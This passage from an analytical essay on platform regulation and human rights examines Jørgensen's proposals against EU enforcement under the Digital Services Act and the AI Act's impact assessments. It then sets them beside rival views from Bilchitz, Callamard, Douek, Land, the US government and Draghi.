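In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for the deceptive design of its blue checkmarks, a deficient advertising archive and its failure to give researchers access to public data. It also fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million, and by October 2026 had backed the company's plan to comply, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026).

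Complaint procedures are closer to Jørgensen's concerns. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram made it too difficult for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. Just over a year later it accepted Meta's commitments to make both procedures easily accessible, as EUbusiness reported in *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). Under the DSA the Commission can make such commitments binding and fine a company that breaks them, which the GNI could never do. However, an accessible procedure does not ensure a good decision, and Meta still decides the first complaint itself.

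Most of the recent cases concern harm that platforms failed to prevent. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission criticised Meta's handling of scam advertisements. It said that Meta had identified the risk, but that the risk remained largely unchanged across the company's first four annual risk assessments. It also said that Meta had not properly examined familiar tactics, such as AI-generated images of public figures recommending investments. The finding is preliminary and Meta can contest it. If the Commission is right, a company can carry out compulsory assessments for years without dealing adequately with a known problem. The Commission opened its investigation in April 2024, so even the provisional result took more than two and a half years.

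Other preliminary findings concern the design of services. In July 2026 the Commission found that features of Instagram and Facebook encouraged addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. In November it told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). These cases fit Jørgensen's argument that due diligence should cover the business itself. They provide little evidence on whether the DSA prevents platforms from deleting too much lawful speech, which was her main reservation in 2023.

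Outsiders need data to answer that question. The DSA lets a wide group of researchers ask for data that is already public, and lets vetted researchers ask for non-public data to study systemic risks. The best evidence of the earlier situation in Denmark is the Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Access Denied* (2025), which reports a survey of 222 researchers who had worked with data from the largest platforms. Of these, 51% had avoided particular platforms because they could not get data, 44% had avoided certain methods for fear of breaching a company's terms of service, and a third had redesigned a project already under way. The survey left out researchers who never obtained any data, so these figures may understate the problem.

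The ministry's survey took place in August and September 2024, before the detailed rules on non-public data took effect in October 2025, so it provides a baseline but does not show how well the new system works. The duty to share public data already applied, however, and besides fining X, the Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok were making access too burdensome.

Limits on data collection depend mainly on other laws. The Digital Markets Act, a companion regulation on competition, restricts how the largest companies combine personal data without consent. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the act for making users choose between letting it combine their data and paying for a service without advertisements. The fine penalised the kind of forced consent that Jørgensen had criticised, but it concerned one company's terms and left advertising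 based on personal data lawful.

### Impact assessments for automated decisions

Jørgensen's concern with algorithms covers public authorities as well as platforms. After her 2019 book appeared, she said in an interview with APC, an international network of internet rights groups, that laws and policies relying on automated decision-making should undergo human rights impact assessment. She was particularly concerned about public services, because people depend on them for basic rights. Her institute was then examining how Danish authorities used profiling and automated decisions.

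The EU's AI Act of 2024 made a related kind of assessment compulsory. It bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and classes others as high-risk, including certain systems for recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification. Before first using a high-risk system, some organisations must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could cause, how people will oversee it, and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong. They must then report the result to a supervisory authority.

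This duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for these high-risk systems to December 2027 at the latest. Even on the original timetable, organisations would have had only four months' experience of the assessments by December 2026.

Jørgensen and Anja Møller Pedersen, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, examined the duty in a 2026 article. They consider it very positive that the law obliges both public and private bodies to deal with AI's effects on human rights. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies are only expected to respect human rights. They think the EU has turned that expectation into a legal obligation. The obligation comes from an EU regulation, so it does not change their starting point that human rights treaties bind states.

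Jørgensen and Pedersen are concerned about who weighs the rights against the risks. Suppose a local authority wants to use AI to decide which families its social workers should visit. The system might find children in danger sooner, but it would process intimate information and might wrongly single out some groups. Normally a legislature would debate how much intrusion the benefit justifies and write the limits into law. Under the AI Act, the authority itself makes much of that judgement if the system is high-risk. Jørgensen and Pedersen accept that this allows flexibility but argue that the authority's decision has less democratic legitimacy than the legislature's, even if the authority is equally competent.

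In the APC interview, Jørgensen had asked for assessments of proposed laws, which inform legislators while they can still change or reject a law. An assessment under the AI Act comes after legislators have delegated the decision. The two could be combined, with a legislature setting the main limits and each user of the technology assessing how it would work locally.

The AI Act's duty also mostly misses the companies that concern Jørgensen most, because it falls on organisations that use high-risk systems, while the tech giants typically develop them. She and Pedersen expect the duty to give developers a strong incentive to respect rights too, since their customers will have to assess what they buy. That incentive depends on customers having enough information and bargaining power, and Jørgensen and Pedersen themselves note that public authorities can find it hard to explain complex systems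 built by private companies.

Jørgensen and Pedersen therefore put much of the remaining burden on regulators and on the people affected, who can seek explanations and complain. But people often don't know that AI played a part in a decision about them, so they can hardly challenge it, and supervision has to make up for this. The EU and its member states can delegate the first assessment, but they remain responsible under European human rights law for protecting people's rights.

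## Rival views on who should be bound and by what standard

Jørgensen's remedy depends on states writing good laws and on human rights standards being suitable for platforms. Some critics want international law to bind companies directly, because they do not trust every state to legislate. Others doubt that standards written for states can guide a company that moderates millions of posts. The US government sees European regulation of this kind as a threat to free speech, and some economists see it as a burden on European firms.

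### Direct duties for companies

David Bilchitz, a South African legal scholar, thinks the UN Guiding Principles demand too little of companies. In a 2013 chapter, *A Chasm between 'Is' and 'Ought'?*, he argues that if a state has a duty to protect people from a company that would violate their rights, the company must already have an obligation not to violate them. Ruggie based companies' responsibility on what society expects of them, which Bilchitz considers too weak a foundation. He has also argued that companies should help to realise rights as well as avoid violating them.

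Bilchitz's argument that the state's duty to protect people implies duties for companies is open to challenge, because a state can owe protection against something that has no duties. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), for example, the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had failed to protect a town's residents from mudslides. The UN Human Rights Committee's view that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not directly bind private parties under international law also counts against the argument.

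Agnès Callamard, who later became secretary general of Amnesty International, makes a more practical argument in her chapter of Jørgensen's 2019 book. She accepts that, on the prevailing view, companies have no legal human rights obligations. But she adopts the legal scholar Andrew Clapham's suggestion that a non-state actor's obligations should depend on its capacity, context and promises. Platforms have the technical capacity to remove or restore content across borders, which most states lack. Several are close to monopolies, and many have publicly promised to defend free expression.

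Callamard also points to cases where international law has begun to apply to actors other than states. An African Union treaty adopted in 2014 would let a regional court prosecute companies for certain international crimes. Ben Emmerson, then a UN expert on counter-terrorism, argued that the armed group ISIL had to respect freedom of expression in the territory it controlled. These examples show that direct duties are conceivable, but they concern international crimes and control of territory, which are very different from deleting lawful speech such as a joke about a minister.

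The Covenant's drafting history gives some support to both sides. Delegates rejected a proposal to protect expression only against government interference, because private monopolies over the media could do as much harm. Molly Land, an American legal scholar who also contributed to the 2019 book, concludes that Article 19 applies directly to private actors in some circumstances. Callamard thinks the same debates show that the drafters recognised private power but declined to give private actors the obligations of states.

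Callamard sees two ways forward. One is much stronger self-regulation, modeled on the private security industry. An association of governments, companies and civil society groups now backs that industry's 2010 code of conduct, and it has procedures for certifying companies, monitoring them and handling complaints. The other is an international legal framework, possibly a treaty, that makes internet companies duty bearers. But she warned in 2019 that a treaty negotiated in the political climate of the time would probably weaken human rights protection. Direct duties are therefore her long-term aim, and she did not recommend rushing into negotiations.

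States were already negotiating a broader treaty on business and human rights. The UN Human Rights Council set up a working group to negotiate it in 2014, by 20 votes to 14, with the United States and the council's EU members voting against. According to the UN's *Draft Programme of Work* (2025), the group is to prepare a legally binding instrument covering transnational corporations and other businesses. At the group's eleventh session, in October 2025, the British government reaffirmed its commitment to the existing UN Guiding Principles in its *UK Statement for the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations*.

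The twelfth session of the treaty talks opened in Geneva on 12 October 2026 and was due to close four days later (APA-OTS, *UN-Verhandlungen zu Wirtschaft und Menschenrechten*, 2026). Fandel (2026) reported in *Binding Treaty talks open, Checkmate on corporate power* that campaigners at Friends of the Earth International saw a strong treaty "on the horizon" after twelve years. CIDSE (2026), a network of Catholic development organisations, was more guarded, welcoming the year's consultations but wanting the next draft to deal better with victims' access to justice and companies' global value chains. It asked negotiators to put substance before speed and called the EU's engagement crucial.

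Even a completed treaty might not impose the direct duties on companies that Bilchitz and Callamard want. The draft that the working group published in 2023 places its obligations on states, which would have to pass laws on due diligence and liability. That is closer to Jørgensen's remedy.

The main disagreement is over people whose own state is unwilling to protect them or abuses them. Nobody could have expected Myanmar's military to pass a law protecting the Rohingya on Facebook. Land warns that relying on states to regulate may fail because states have their own reasons for wanting to control communication.

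Jørgensen has not answered Callamard or Bilchitz directly. In the introduction to the 2019 book, she cites Bilchitz among critics who object that the UN Guiding Principles put no binding obligations on companies. One can infer a reply from her other work. She proposed that Europe act alone, and European laws now bind the largest platforms while the treaty is still a draft. A treaty that put duties directly on companies would also need a court accessible to victims. Callamard herself describes how the US Supreme Court, in *Kiobel* (2013), narrowed one of the main routes for suing companies over abuses committed abroad.

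This reply works only if European rules help people outside Europe. Researchers could test that by comparing how a company such as Facebook treats users in Denmark and in countries with weak or abusive governments. If both groups get reasons for removals, a working appeal and enough moderators who know their language, regulation by a few willing states may achieve much of what Callamard wants. Her case for international duties becomes much stronger if only users in the EU get those protections.

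### Whether human rights law suits platforms

In *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021), Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar at Stanford, argues that human rights law gives platforms less guidance than its supporters suggest. Its rules on speech were written with governments in mind and leave room for very different answers. A company can choose the interpretation that suits it and gain legitimacy from the language of rights without changing much. Douek still sees some value in that language, because it gives companies and their critics common terms for arguing about decisions.

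Her work on moderation at scale makes the problem more concrete. The three-part test gives a fairly clear answer for the joke about the minister. But a platform has to set the level of suspicion at which its software removes a post, and a lower level catches more threats but also deletes more jokes. Courts developed the test to review one restriction at a time. It doesn't specify how many jokes a platform may delete to stop one threat, or how that number should change during an election or a riot.

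Land thinks human rights law can be adapted to private companies. She first identifies removals that only look private, by distinguishing six ways governments influence what platforms remove and applying the law of state responsibility to each.

| Form of influence | Example | Does Land treat the removal as an act of the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A state owns the company or directs its moderation | Yes |
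| Command | A court orders a company to block a website | Yes |
| Delegation | A law makes platforms liable for whatever users post | Yes |
| Notice and takedown | A law makes platforms liable if they ignore a complaint, as NetzDG did | Yes |
| Co-optation | A British police unit reports posts to a platform as breaches of its terms | No, but the report itself is an act of the state |
| Informal pressure | Officials criticise a company in public or telephone it | Usually not |

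The first four kinds of removal would have to pass the three-part test. Jørgensen and Akhtar had not worked out such a general scheme.

For the remaining private decisions, Land proposes duties that vary with a platform's power. Every platform would have to be open about its rules, hear complaints and remedy harm. Dominant platforms would also have to justify their moderation policies under the three-part test, although they could count their commercial interests and their other users' preferences as legitimate aims. The proposal answers Douek's point that a company is not a government, but it does little to settle how many mistakes a platform may make. Counting commercial interests as a legitimate aim could also let a platform justify much of what it already does.

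Jørgensen's work also suggests a reply to Douek, though this too is an inference. She wants due diligence to cover a company's whole operation, so an assessor could examine its software settings as well as single posts. The right to an explanation and an appeal would then deal with mistakes in individual cases. Douek's objection still weakens Jørgensen's 2021 proposal that companies apply the same standards as states when they remove content, because a platform could sincerely adopt those standards and not know where to set its filters.

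An experiment could show how serious the problem is by having trained reviewers judge the same large sample of posts, with half the reviewers using a platform's own rules and half using the three-part test. The test would be giving useful guidance if the reviewers using it agreed with one another more often and deleted less lawful speech without leaving up more threats. If they disagreed just as often as the others, Douek would be right that the test leaves too much open.

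Other critics say that the focus on individual rights misses the power of the platforms. *The Promise and Perils of Human Rights for Governing Digital Platforms* (Belic, Canfield and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a Tech Policy Press symposium on this question, cites critical scholarship suggesting that individual, state-oriented rights have been as likely to stabilise corporate power as to challenge it. For example, a user who wins an appeal gets a post back, but the company still owns the forum and decides how its feed works.

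Belic and colleagues introduce contributors who respond to this criticism in different ways. Yohannes Ayalew argues that current approaches favour individualism and neglect most African languages, and proposes adding collective rights and communal duties. Dominique Carlon looks at spam policies, which let platforms remove or promote content for commercial reasons while presenting themselves as careful guardians of expression. Kebene Wodajo and Catherine McDonald criticise human rights law for depending on states that may lack the money or the will to act. Stefania Di Stefano defends human rights law. She thinks that the critics assume too strict a line between states and companies, and that the language of rights can be used against private power.

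Jørgensen would probably accept much of the structural critics' diagnosis. In the 2019 introduction, she describes how platforms' code and business model set the conditions for public life, and observes that media scholars who study this power rarely connect it with human rights law. She and the critics disagree about remedies. Explanations, appeals and impact assessments leave a company free to keep its advertising business. The limits on data collection that she supports go further, since they could reduce what a platform earns from knowing its users. If platforms comply with these rules for years while their data collection and market share continue to grow, the structural critics will have the better argument.

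Del Campo, Zara and Álvarez Ugarte, researchers based in Buenos Aires, make nearly the opposite complaint about Europe in *Reclaiming Human Rights for Platform Governance* (2025). They think the DSA moved away from human rights when it organised its main duties around risk. The largest platforms must assess "systemic risks", a term the act does not define, and harm to fundamental rights is only one category alongside others such as effects on elections, public security, public health and users' well-being.

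Much of the speech that might affect those things is lawful. Del Campo and colleagues argue that a platform can hardly reduce such risks without acting on lawful posts, for example by showing them to fewer people. When a platform does so under a legal mandate, they consider it a public interference with expression that must pass the three-part test. They think the mandate fails the first step because its terms are too vague for anyone to foresee what platforms must do. Heavy fines then encourage platforms to remove more than necessary.

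They also discuss a compromise from the legal scholar Martin Husovec, under which platforms would respond to risky but lawful speech only with content-neutral measures, such as changes that affect all posts equally. They agree that the Commission cannot require more than that, but think even neutral measures need strict scrutiny because people have a right to speak and to receive information. By contrast, a city may replace car lanes with cycle lanes because nobody has a fundamental right to drive quickly.

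Applying the three-part test to the statute rather than to individual posts avoids much of Douek's difficulty. It is also compatible with Jørgensen's request that the Commission set criteria for risk analyses. Del Campo and colleagues want the Commission to define systemic risk and interpret each category of risk in line with human rights standards. They also want risk assessments to treat governments as a possible source of harm.

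### State regulation as a threat to speech

The US government made its objection to the DSA official policy in February 2025. At the Munich Security Conference, Vice President JD Vance accused European officials of planning to shut down social media during unrest. A week later, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum in which he threatened tariffs over foreign regulation of American technology companies and ordered officials to examine whether European rules encouraged those companies to restrict speech. In August, the State Department told its diplomats to lobby against the DSA.

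Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee argued in a July 2025 report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat*, that large platforms tend to use one set of rules worldwide, so European pressure to change those rules can also limit what Americans say to one another. The report criticised a European Commission workshop whose training exercise treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. After the Commission fined X in December 2025, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner responsible for the Digital Services Act, and four anti-disinformation and anti-hate campaigners from entering the United States.

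Breton had given the critics some evidence in August 2024, when he warned Elon Musk in a letter that the Commission was watching for content that might incite violence or hate. Musk was about to interview Trump on X. The Commission said Breton had not cleared the letter with its president. Del Campo and colleagues, who have no interest in protecting American companies, cite the warning as an example of official pressure over lawful speech.

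The Commission answers that national and EU laws determine what is illegal, while the DSA governs platforms' procedures. The act applies to every company serving people in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Commission has also said that platforms make more than 99% of their moderation decisions on their own initiative under their own terms, and that orders from authorities account for a tiny share. The Commission's fine on X was not for refusing to delete posts.

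The 99% figure is less reassuring than it seems because it does not distinguish voluntary removals from those that the law encouraged. A platform that deletes a lawful post because it fears a DSA investigation may still record the deletion as enforcement of its own terms.

Direct evidence is limited. In a 2024 study, *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?*, The Future of Free Speech examined deleted comments on Facebook and YouTube in France, Germany and Sweden. Depending on the sample, 87.5% to 99.7% were lawful. But many lawful comments break a platform's rules, and commenters or page owners may have deleted some themselves. The study also came too early to measure the DSA's effect. Lawyers could test this better by assessing random samples of posts removed before and after the DSA took effect, together with the platforms' internal reasons for removing them.

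Jørgensen shares part of the American concern, as her criticism of NetzDG shows, but she disagrees with the US government about private power. In her view, when a platform removes a lawful joke, the user loses something even if no official asked for the removal, and a state may need to act.

American constitutional law makes that second step difficult. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered laws from Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could remove or rank users' posts. The states said they were protecting users from bias. NetChoice, a trade association that represents Facebook and YouTube, said the laws interfered with the platforms' own speech.

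The court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But a majority said that a platform that selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed by its own standards is engaging in expression that the First Amendment protects. It added that a government cannot change that selection simply to produce a better balance of opinions. Three of the nine justices agreed with sending the cases back but called this discussion nonbinding.

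Under *Moody*, a US law that made Facebook apply the three-part test to every removal would probably fail, because it would force the company to carry posts it wanted to exclude. Jørgensen's procedural demands might survive. The laws at issue in *Moody* also required platforms to explain individual removals, and the court told the lower courts to ask whether that requirement unduly burdened the platforms' expression. The court left open how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and reflect no editorial standards.

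*Moody* does not bind European states. A reply inferred from Jørgensen's work is that European human rights law also protects users, and that states must weigh users' interest in speaking against the company's freedom to run its service. The conflict is partly about values, because evidence could show how much lawful speech each system removes, but not whether Facebook's choice of posts deserves the same protection as a newspaper's.

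### The cost to European firms

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known economic case against Europe's digital rules in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024). He counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. He argued that large companies can pay lawyers to deal with these laws and regulators, while young European firms struggle to grow.

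Some research on the General Data Protection Regulation supports him. Mert Demirer and colleagues, in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), found that EU firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms within two years of the regulation taking effect. They estimated that it raised the cost of data by about 20% on average. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and half as many new ones arrived.

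These results are serious, but neither study measures the value of greater privacy, and storing less data was one of the law's purposes. The results also do not apply directly to the DSA, which exempts small firms from many of its duties and places the heaviest ones on the largest services. Most of these services are American or Chinese, though the German retailer Zalando is one of them. The Commission says that a growing firm can follow one European law more easily than 27 national ones.

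The economic objection is harder for Jørgensen to answer than for the Commission, because her institute wanted due diligence from small companies too. She could reply that the risk-based requirements it proposed would demand little of a small firm with a harmless product, though this reply is again an inference. Whether that works in practice depends on how much compliance costs small firms. Comparing investment, hiring and new services among similar firms just above and below the DSA's size thresholds would help show whether its duties hold European companies back.
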